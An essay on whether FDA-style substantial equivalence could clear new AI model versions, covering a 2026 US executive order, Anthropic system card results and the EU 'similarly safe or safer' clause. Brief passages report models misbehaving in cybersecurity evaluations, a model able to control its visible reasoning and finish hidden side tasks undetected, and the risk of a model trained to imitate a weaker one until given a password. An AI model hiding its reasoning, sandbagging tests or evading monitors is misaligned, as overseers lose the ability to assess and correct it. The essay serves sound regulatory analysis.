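# Substantial equivalence as a template for clearing new versions of AI models

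## Device clearance, AI model versions and the state of pre-release review

Substantial equivalence is the standard the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to judge most moderate-risk medical devices that need its review before sale. A manufacturer has to show that a new device has the same intended use as one already legally on the market and is as safe and effective, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. The procedure is called "510(k)", after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA before they start selling a device.

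Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are also released as series of similar versions. A developer may release several versions in a year, and assessing the risks of each one thoroughly takes time and specialist staff. In principle, a regulator could follow the FDA's approach to devices and check only whether a new version differs in any way that matters from a *reference model*, a version that someone has already assessed. Whether that would work depends a good deal on the FDA's test, which is more specific than the phrase "substantially equivalent" suggests.

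### The steps of a 510(k) decision

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice, and most are exempt from the 510(k). Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices about which too little is known to write such controls. A new device that needs review starts in Class III by default, and its maker usually gets it into a lower class through a 510(k). If the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to a *predicate* (the already marketed device with which the maker compares it), the new device joins the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. The maker must file at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, and can't sell it until the FDA issues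 its order.

In *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA laid out the substantial equivalence decision as a flowchart for its reviewers. One of the worked examples, an artificial knee with a new coating, goes through nearly every step.

The maker first chooses a predicate. Most legally marketed Class I and II devices qualify, including those cleared by comparison with an earlier device, but not those the FDA has taken off the market. In the example, the maker of a knee implant with coating X chooses a knee implant with coating A as the predicate.

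Next, the two devices must have the same intended use. Both are knee implants, so they meet this requirement. The test is looser than it sounds because the FDA separates intended use from the narrower "indications for use." For example, a plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends have different indications, but both are intended to fix broken long bones. A new indication becomes a new intended use only when it may affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison can't evaluate. By the FDA's own count, about 10% of its refusals rested on this ground. The FDA also doesn't let a maker match the use of one device and the technology of another that has a different use, which it calls a "split predicate."

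The reviewer then compares the two devices' technological characteristics. These count as different if there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. If there is no such change, the device is substantially equivalent and the inquiry ends. Coating X has a different chemical profile from coating A, so the inquiry into the knee implant continues.

The next step, which in principle decides most cases, is to determine whether the differences raise *different questions* of safety and effectiveness. With a coating, a reviewer wants to know whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant stays fixed. The same questions would arise for coating A, so the new implant passes this step, although nobody has yet shown that coating X does well on either. If the coating had raised a question that never arose for the predicate, the device would have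 failed as a matter of law, however good its test results.

The last step is to review the performance data. The Digital Medicine Society's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*, a redrawn copy of the FDA's, divides this step into two questions, "Are the methods acceptable?" and "Do the data demonstrate substantial equivalence?" To justify its methods, the knee maker may point to a hip implant that already has coating X and argue that the tests used on the hip also suit the knee. The FDA calls a device used this way a "reference device". (It differs from a reference model in the AI case, which would be the counterpart of the predicate. A reference device only supports the choice of test methods or reference values.) A home blood glucose meter illustrates the data needed for the second question. The maker checks the new meter against an accurate laboratory instrument and compares its error with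 the predicate's error against the same kind of instrument. The new meter only needs to be as accurate as the predicate, even if the predicate is not very accurate.

The FDA asks for more evidence the more a device differs from its predicate, if the differences could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But by law it may ask only for the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence. A maker whose submission fails for lack of data can file again with more. If the submission fails because the device has no predicate, has a new intended use, or differs in a way that raises new questions, the device is in Class III. The maker must then seek premarket approval or, if the device is eligible, a "De Novo" classification, which exists for new kinds of device with no suitable predicate.

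Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself. In a 510(k) review, the FDA relies partly on its earlier decision about the predicate device.

### What a model version consists of

It is less obvious what counts as the "device" for an AI model. A single product name covers several layers, and the developer can change most of them separately.

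*Pretraining* is the large first training run. The developer tunes a neural network's *weights*, a huge number of adjustable values, on an enormous body of text and other data until the network predicts that data well. This is usually the long and expensive part. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is further training that shapes how the model behaves, either by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results). During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse some requests. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model repeatedly and sell each result as a new release.

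Other changes do not alter the weights. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation, and an employee can rewrite it in an afternoon. *Safeguards* outside the model include filters that screen requests and answers, and rules about which customers get which functions. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so that it can run programs or browse the web. The *inference budget* is the amount of computation the model may use on a task, which determines how long it can reason and how many attempts it gets.

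A *model version* is a distinct release, consisting of the weights and the post-training, safeguards and settings that ship with them. The harness is hard to fit into this definition because customers often build their own, and a model that a regulator tested in one harness may be used mostly in another. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed, because the developer chooses them, and a step from 4.7 to 4.8 could mean a new pretraining run or a few weeks of extra post-training. A device maker has to describe its changes in materials and design to the FDA, whereas the buyer of an AI model usually gets only a name and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

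### Who reviews frontier models now

In the United States, frontier models do not need approval before release. Developers test their own models and decide whether to release them, and the government evaluates some advanced models by agreement with the companies. European Union law places duties on developers who sell there, and some US states have passed their own laws. Any binding federal rules would have to come from Congress, as Michigan Public noted in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

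For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, it looked as if the federal government might go further. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security holes in software. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying an executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

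President Trump called off the signing of a first version of the executive order on 21 May because he worried that it would get in the way of the American lead over China, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30.

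The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about hacking and is narrower than Hassett's remark or most of the headlines suggested. Trump directed several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Press reports describe the 30 days as running up to public release, but in the order they run up to release "to other trusted partners". For a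 model like Mythos, which was released first to a small group of companies, that could be months before public release.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. On the day of the signing, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that some people had feared the order could turn into an "FDA for AI", but that it "expressly forbids" any such regime. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes his post at length. Tech Policy Press, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, read the clause the same way and found similar language in the May draft. This makes Hassett's drug comparison seem like a careless remark, or at least a plan that was never put in writing.

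The clause in the June order withholds authority rather than forbidding licensing outright. An agency can't cite the section as its legal basis for licensing models, but Congress can still pass a licensing law. The clause also matters for the device analogy because a 510(k) is a form of preclearance. It is lighter than drug approval, but the maker still has to wait for the FDA's order. A mandatory scheme of that kind for AI would have no basis in the June order, while a comparison with a reference model inside the voluntary framework would be compatible with it.

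Critics doubted that participation would be voluntary in practice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute mostly welcomed the order, but told O'Brien that it was vague about how the NSA director would choose models for scrutiny. He said the government could use that much discretion against companies it was fighting with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

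### What became of the framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not describe the framework's contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Officials then briefed a handful of companies and told them the text would stay private. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

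In September, more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that secrecy favors the largest developers, since smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The few leaked details, which come from Axios and are repeated second-hand in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), are thin evidence. They indicate that the reviews cover only closed models, that the models are kept in secure environments, and that the developer's own staff have limited use of them during the 30 days.

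Since then the administration's attention has moved from releases to companies. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarized in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At a 3 December meeting, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a first compliance review by a board committee by 31 January, as CNA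 reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these reported commitments is a procedure for clearing a particular version.

The order doesn't mention updates to existing models. In the same post of 2 June, however, Sacks wrote that officials had agreed the order was for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for "incremental version numbers of existing models", such as the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. This social media post is the clearest public statement on whether updates are treated differently from new models. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished framework contains the same distinction.

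The post and the order would also treat some models differently. Suppose the NSA sets a fixed threshold and a model crosses it. A later version that is no better at hacking is still over the threshold, so it is also a covered frontier model under the order, and the government could ask for another 30 days with it. On Sacks's account, officials would leave that version alone. The order would also cover a release that crosses the threshold for the first time even if its version number rises only slightly, while Sacks's example seems to let it through. To apply his distinction, somebody would have to compare 4.8 with 4.7 to establish that it is only a small step.

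## What it would mean to clear a model by comparison

If a regulator compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and found little difference, it would still need a reason to let 4.8 through on that basis. The FDA's reason for clearing a knee implant with a new coating carries over to AI models as an argument with four premises:

1. Somebody assessed the reference model properly and found its risk acceptable.
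2. The new version is close to the reference model in every respect that bears on risk.
3. The developer can show that closeness more cheaply than it could show, from scratch, that the new version is safe.
4. The world has not changed since the assessment in ways that make the old level of risk unacceptable.

Unlike the other premises, the premise about cost could be false and the new version still be acceptably safe. But then the regulator might as well do a full reassessment, meaning a complete risk assessment using evidence about that version itself.

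Nobody seems to have published a proposal to clear frontier models in this way. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have premarket approval in mind, not the 510(k). The nearest existing rule is a European clause on "similarly safe or safer" models. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed, covered models whose training made them likely to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in 2024. But the drafters used this comparison to decide which models the bill would cover, not to excuse models from review.

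### Relative and absolute safety

Substantial equivalence is a relative standard. Write $R_{ref}$ for the risk of the reference model, $R_{new}$ for the risk of the new version, and $\delta$ for the largest increase in risk that the comparison could have missed. A successful comparison establishes that

$R_{new} \le R_{ref} + \delta$.

The regulator wants to know whether $R_{new} \le T$, where $T$ is the most risk it will accept. The comparison can establish this only if $R_{ref} + \delta \le T$, and it provides no evidence about $R_{ref}$, which has to come from the original assessment. If the reference model carried a serious risk that nobody noticed, the new version is cleared with the same risk.

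Some regulators set absolute standards. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, cites a US rule for commercial space launches that caps the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast at 0.0001. Salvador thinks nobody can reasonably expect similar precision for frontier AI, because we have so little experience of its harms.

Comparing two models looks attractive because both can take the same test, and if the test is too easy, it is too easy for both. An evaluator may be able to say with some confidence that one version is no better at writing malware than another without knowing how much damage either would cause.

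Relative and absolute judgments can move in opposite directions, as they did in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) Mythos 5.1 did better overall than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in an automated audit of behavior. Yet Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", because its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations and those incidents had made it less certain of its earlier judgment. A regulator who looked only at the comparison would have recorded an improvement, and might have cleared Mythos 5.1 on the basis of the earlier "very low" rating, which Anthropic no longer held.

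A regulator could require a full, independent assessment of any version used as a reference, which would be stricter than the FDA's rule for predicates. This would make an unsafe reference less likely, although assessors can't test for dangers they haven't thought of.

Defenders of the comparison can also point out that refusing a new version doesn't remove the old one. If Mythos 5 is already on sale and the regulator refuses an equally risky Mythos 5.1, customers will keep using Mythos 5, so the regulator has to act against Mythos 5 itself to reduce the risk. I think this is right when one version replaces another and people use it about as much as before. But a better or cheaper version attracts more use, so the same risk per task adds up to a larger total. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task on agentic coding benchmarks, where the model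 works through programming tasks on its own.

### Putting a general-purpose model through the steps

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so Fable 5 is the obvious reference model for a trial run of the FDA's steps.

Intended use is hard to compare for a general-purpose model. A knee implant is for replacing a knee joint, but Fable 5.1 is for writing code, reading contracts, answering medical questions and anything else a customer can put into words. If the developer describes the use that broadly, nearly every chatbot on the market has the same intended use and the step excludes almost nothing. If the developer lists the uses one by one, customers will soon find others. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, people may not know all the applications of a frontier model even after they have built it. The FDA has similarly noted that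 generative AI in medical devices can produce outputs that never appeared in the training data.

Even narrow medical AI fits poorly into the FDA's device categories. The radiologist Hugh Harvey complained that the FDA gives the same product code to software that spots collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and software that spots aneurysms on head scans, because both flag urgent cases (Harvey (2023), in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*).

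A worse problem than vagueness is that comparing intended uses can miss the dangers of frontier models that most worry governments. Those dangers come from uses the developer forbids, or from things the model does that nobody asked for, whereas a bad knee implant hurts people who use it exactly as the maker intended. Anthropic doesn't intend anyone to build a weapon with Fable 5.1, and the model's intended use would be the same if it were ten times better at helping someone build one.

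A list of risk scenarios could serve this purpose instead. Each scenario would set out who might cause what harm, what the model would have to contribute, and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. Anthropic already uses two such scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, the model gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. In the other, it replaces the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help make a known weapon but couldn't replace the experts.

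For each scenario, the regulator would ask whether the new version makes the harm more likely or more severe than the reference model did. If a scenario had never applied to the reference model, it would correspond to a "different question" in a 510(k), and the new version would need a full reassessment.

The weakness is that nobody can be sure the list is complete. Salvador, who would also rely on such a list, compares it with the rules for airliners. A flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit because somebody imagined both pilots passing out. AI regulators have had a few years to think of such things, compared with decades for aviation regulators. They may also assume that future harms will resemble past ones, or miss failures that are dangerous only in combination.

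A scenario missing from the list matters somewhat less in a comparison than in a full assessment, because a version that is close to its predecessor in 50 scenarios will probably be close in the 51st as well. But it may not be, and if the reference model was dangerous in the missing scenario, each new version will inherit the danger until someone adds the scenario to the list.

The next step is to compare technological characteristics. New weights are a significant change in design on any ordinary reading, so almost every new model would not count as "the same", and the review would move on to whether the differences matter. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 a configuration of a new large language model, even though its version number suggests a small update.

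Harvey argues that AI products can't pass this step, since no two developers write the same code or train on the same data. But this leaves out the rest of the test, which a device with different technology can still pass. A draft FDA guidance, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, even allows an AI device to be substantially equivalent to a device without AI. Harvey argues more convincingly that models trained on different data probably have different hidden biases, and that the same model can perform well in one place and badly in another. Two versions from one developer may share more of their flaws than two rival products do, but the developer would have to show this.

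That leaves the performance data, where the result depends heavily on the reference model. In Anthropic's behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. In cybersecurity, it matched or exceeded Mythos 5, but it was far more capable than Opus 5 on almost every test. A developer with a free choice would pick Mythos 5 as the reference.

Other results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests about as well as Mythos 5 over long conversations, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Whether that raises a different question depends on the earlier assessment.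 If the assessors measured how well people could monitor the reference model, the developer can repeat the measurement on the new version. If they only assumed that monitoring worked, the new results cast doubt on the earlier assessment's reasoning.

### Whether a comparison saves work

*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) defends comparison as the right method for most devices. It reports that about 98% of devices that need premarket review go through a 510(k), which relies on comparison. It is hard to see how the FDA could examine all of these devices as thoroughly as it examines the other 2%.

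AI regulators would have far fewer products to review but less time for each. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The 30 days that the June executive order allows for government access would take up more than half of that time. A single team that spent 30 days on each of the 17 new leaders would have been busy for 510 of roughly 850 days, and would not have reviewed any release that failed to take the lead.

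The time pressure is a little less severe than these figures suggest. Seven weeks is how long a model stays ahead of all its rivals, and the gap between one developer's releases can be longer. Fable 5.1, for example, came about three months after Fable 5. Government testers can also work while the developer is still running its own tests. If every leading developer has to wait 30 days, the wait doesn't put any of them behind the others, although developers outside the scheme would gain.

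Still, a quick comparison would be useful, but there is serious reason to doubt that comparing models would be quick. When a manufacturer changes the coating on a knee implant, the reviewer knows where to look. Further training adjusts weights that the model uses for many different tasks, so a change meant to improve its coding could affect how it responds to a request about poisons. To show that nothing important has changed, the developer may have to retest nearly everything, which is most of the work of a full reassessment.

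Testing everything again often costs less than testing it the first time. Salvador notes that some evaluations, especially automated ones, cost a lot to set up and much less to repeat. Developers can also build on earlier analysis. For risks from autonomous behavior, Anthropic started from its most recent risk report and considered what Mythos 5.1 changed. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the FDA has floated a similar approach for generative AI devices, in which the maker of a modified device would test it again on the same capabilities.

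The savings are likely to be smaller when people do the testing. Repeating a trial with human volunteers costs about as much as running it the first time, and experts trying to break a model's safeguards have to look for that particular model's weaknesses. The premise about cost is therefore plausible for automated tests but doubtful for some of the most important evidence.

### Changes outside the model

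The weights of a released model stay the same unless the developer replaces them, but what people can do with them changes. Salvador gives as examples new harnesses, which can get more out of an existing model, and advances in automated biology labs, which could make the same model more useful to someone with bad intentions. Users also learn from each other how to get around safeguards. Other changes reduce the danger. Once software companies have fixed the security holes that one model can find, a successor with the same abilities can do less harm.

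The FDA faces this problem too. Its draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data* lists four situations in which a 510(k) may need clinical data, and one of them is a newly identified or increased risk in the predicate. The maker of the new device may then have to provide more evidence than the maker of the old one did.

An AI regulator could go further by retesting the reference model alongside the new version, using current harnesses and attack methods. This would be easier than for most devices, as long as the developer has kept the old weights. It would show whether the old model has become more dangerous since its assessment. If it has, the regulator would still have to decide what to do about that model and any other versions cleared by comparison with it. Harvey points out that when the FDA withdraws a predicate, the devices that relied on it can stay on the market.

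### What exactly the regulator clears

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted.

If a clearance applies to weights, a single decision covers both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a loose precedent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a model with dangerous capabilities fell under the order even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against their use. Covering models regardless of their safeguards is a sensible way to decide which ones deserve attention, since someone may steal the weights or get past the safeguards, but it works badly for clearance. The regulator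 would have to either let Anthropic sell Mythos 5.1 to everybody because Fable 5.1 had passed, or keep Fable 5.1 off the market because of what it could do without its filters.

Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more restrictions. If a clearance applies to a model version together with its safeguards, the two need separate decisions but can share evidence. Anthropic tested them along these lines, using Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to test what ordinary customers would experience. Clearing Fable 5.1 by comparison with Mythos 5.1 may be harder than its added restrictions suggest, because it is open to far more people, including people Anthropic would never have vetted, so even a rare failure of its safeguards could matter more.

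Safeguards also change from release to release and sometimes between releases. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, and its filters stop fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. At release, Anthropic also planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards soon for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. Under a strict rule, each such adjustment would create a new version to clear, even though the weights had not changed.

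Sometimes the product contains a second model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anyone assessing Fable 5 as customers used it would therefore have been assessing Opus 4.8 too. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so many people who can't use Mythos 5.1 directly can still use some of its abilities.

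The most workable arrangement is probably for the capability results to apply to the weights, and the clearance to a stated combination of weights, safeguards and customers. The regulator would also need to know that the weights on sale are the ones it tested. Salvador warns that a developer could get one model approved and release another, or train a model to imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. A model trained to imitate a weaker one could closely resemble its reference model in every test.

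### A rival design from aviation

Salvador would have regulators certify each frontier model against a list of requirements. The scheme follows type certification, the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs. A developer would need permission from a new federal agency before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and again before releasing it.

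The developer would first predict how capable the model would be at various points in training, and the agency could pause training if the model far exceeded those predictions. Meanwhile, the developer and the agency would list the requirements for that model, called its "certification basis", and plan tests for each one. After training, the developer would run the tests, and the agency would repeat a sample of them with full access to the model. The agency would add requirements for unusual features, as the FAA did with 32 "special conditions" for the Airbus A380.

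This is closer to an absolute standard than a 510(k), because a model has to meet the requirements whether or not its predecessor did. Salvador admits that the approach depends on things nobody yet knows how to do well, including writing a complete list of requirements and designing tests that reliably show whether a model meets them.

The procedure for a modified model depends on when it is changed. If the developer fine-tunes it during the review, perhaps because it failed a requirement, the developer must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. A developer who wants to fine-tune a released model against a newly discovered threat notifies the agency, and the model generally stays on the market. It may then go through a sample of the tests again, depending on how significant the change is. Small changes to existing models might not need oversight from the board of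 officials and independent experts that would review most projects. Certificates would not need regular renewal, but the agency and the developer would keep testing released models with the latest methods for drawing out their capabilities.

A modified model can thus keep its certificate after only partial retesting, which is close to clearance by comparison. Salvador doesn't specify how small a change has to be, or how similar the new results must be to the old ones. These gaps would matter less if developers released a new generation every one to two years, as the proposal assumes. With new versions arriving every few months, the agency could end up using the lighter procedure for most of its work.

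## The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

Salvador's aviation-style scheme doesn't specify how similar a modified model's results must be to the old ones. European rules answer this, at least in words. A developer that sells in the European Union can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, and then skip some of the outside scrutiny it would otherwise get.

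The clause is in a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, or they can show it some other way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the clause.

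Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Every signatory has to assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The clause applies to each risk separately, so if a new model is similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks, the developer gets lighter treatment for manipulation only. The FDA, by contrast, clears or refuses a device as a whole.

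### Which models can serve as the reference

A model usually qualifies as a "safe reference model" through a full assessment. The developer must have identified and analysed the model's systemic risks, found them acceptable, and sent its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can also serve as a reference without such an assessment, even though its developer has until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission. A comparison with one of these models may therefore rest only on the absence of known problems. This matters more for small, cheap models, which are only now becoming as capable as those on sale in mid-2025, than for flagship models, which passed that level long ago.

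The developer also needs enough insight into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes that a developer has this insight into its own models. It presumes the same for anyone else's model only if the developer has all the information it would need to do a full assessment itself, including the weights. So OpenAI probably could not use a Claude model as its reference, whereas a device maker can choose a rival's product as its predicate. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

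The code is less clear about whether a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next one, as the FDA allows for devices. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that relied on the clause may have skipped part of it. If such a model loses its special status, its developer may have to finish "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that the assessment was incomplete until then. On that reading, each new model must be compared with a fully assessed model (or one from before July 2025), so long chains can't form. A developer could argue that a model which used a permitted exemption has completed everything the code required.

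The text also doesn't stop a developer from using different references for different risks. The FDA bans split predicates to stop makers from combining the convenient parts of two devices. The European rule is less worrying because the developer still compares one whole model with another for each risk, but it lets the developer choose the most favorable reference each time.

### What the new model has to match

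The developer first looks for systemic risks in the new model and compares the ways they could lead to harm with those for the reference model. If the developer can reasonably foresee a materially different scenario, the comparison fails. This is much like the FDA's "different questions" step.

Benchmark scores come next. On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, meaning tests that are fairly quick to run, the new model must score no higher than the reference model. If $s_i^{new}$ and $s_i^{ref}$ are the two models' scores on benchmark $i$, the requirement is

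$s_i^{new} \le s_i^{ref} + \epsilon$ for every $i$,

where $\epsilon$ is a "negligible margin of error". A low score counts as safe, so the drafters evidently had tests of dangerous abilities in mind and not tests of good behavior.

The margin greatly affects whether a new model passes. Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores differ only by independent random noise. Without a margin, the new model has about a 50% chance of passing any one benchmark, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing all of ten. The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error, which makes passing harder. A developer with noisy results should presumably require the new model to score somewhat below the reference model. The code gives no number for either margin, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions from the same data.

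A developer might try to keep a model's scores low by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. The code's testing rules should prevent this, because they require evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do and to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse it.

The remaining condition covers whatever the benchmarks miss. The developer must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. (Affordances are what a model's setting lets it do, for example through the tools and computing power it has.) There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

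The word "known" is a weakness, because a developer that never tests whether its new model deceives people won't know if it does so more often. Signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but the clause gives them little reason to test thoroughly.

### What the developer can skip

Once a model qualifies, its developer may leave out the following:

- testing by independent external evaluators before release, for the risk in question
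- free access for outside evaluators after release, again for that risk, which would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards
- the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, if the model qualifies for every identified risk
- a public summary of that report.

A developer whose models all qualify need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either. Unlike the rule on six-monthly updates, the rule on public summaries doesn't specify that a model must qualify for every risk. It would be odd, though, if a model that qualified only for manipulation also exempted its developer from publishing a summary about cyberattacks, and the drafters ask readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose.

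The developer still has to monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. By launch, it must also send the AI Office a report in which it justifies its choice of reference model and explains how the new model meets each condition. It must still protect the weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

How much of its own testing the developer can drop is less clear. Samwald and colleagues don't list internal evaluations among the exemptions. But they refer to "reduced" parts of the assessment, and specifying light-weight benchmarks would make little sense if the developer had to run the heavy ones anyway. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say developers don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

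The clearest benefit to the developer is skipping the external evaluation, which could save about four weeks. The drafters consider 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and external evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same terms. But the developer skips this step by claiming that there is no important difference, and external evaluators are the people most likely to find a difference that the developer missed.

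This can reasonably be defended if the reference model had its own external evaluation, because outsiders have then already looked for the main dangers in a model at least as capable. Evaluators are scarce, and their time is probably better spent on a new flagship than on smaller models in the same family. The defence fails if the reference model dates from before July 2025 and no outsider ever evaluated it.

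### If the reference model loses its status

A reference model loses its status if, for example, an incident gives reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that depended on it. If it can't find one, it must do everything it had skipped for that model.

This is stricter than the American rule, under which devices can stay on the market after the FDA withdraws their predicate. But six months is long enough for a developer that releases models as often as Anthropic to replace the dependent model.

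The six months apply only to the missing assessment work. If the incident shows that the dependent model is unacceptably dangerous, a separate commitment requires the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer would have to consider this quickly, because a model that closely resembles the reference model probably shares its fault.

### A smaller sibling

The clause fits small models best. For example, a developer might fully assess a large model and then train a smaller, cheaper one on similar data. The smaller model should qualify if it scores lower on tests of hacking and virology, nobody can think of a new way for it to cause harm, and its safeguards are as good as the large model's.

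The small model's low price could still keep it from counting as similarly safe. Samwald and colleagues list the number of users, and the ability to run a model at high volume, among the possible sources of systemic risk. A model that is slightly less able to manipulate people but reaches 20 times as many of them may not be similarly safe. The developer's release plans matter too. If it published the small model's weights after keeping the large model's private, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the developer would have to show that the small model was too weak for this to matter.

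### A more capable successor

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. If Anthropic had tried to use Mythos 5 as the reference for that risk, any clearly higher score would have counted against the newer model. The rule makes an exception for "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in the risk. Both conditions must hold, so a large gain doesn't qualify even if the developer believes it is harmless.

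Better safeguards don't make up for higher scores either, because the clause, despite its name, is primarily a limit on capability. A successor might be far better at finding security holes but have filters that almost nobody can get past. It would fail because of its scores, even if it were safer in use than its predecessor.

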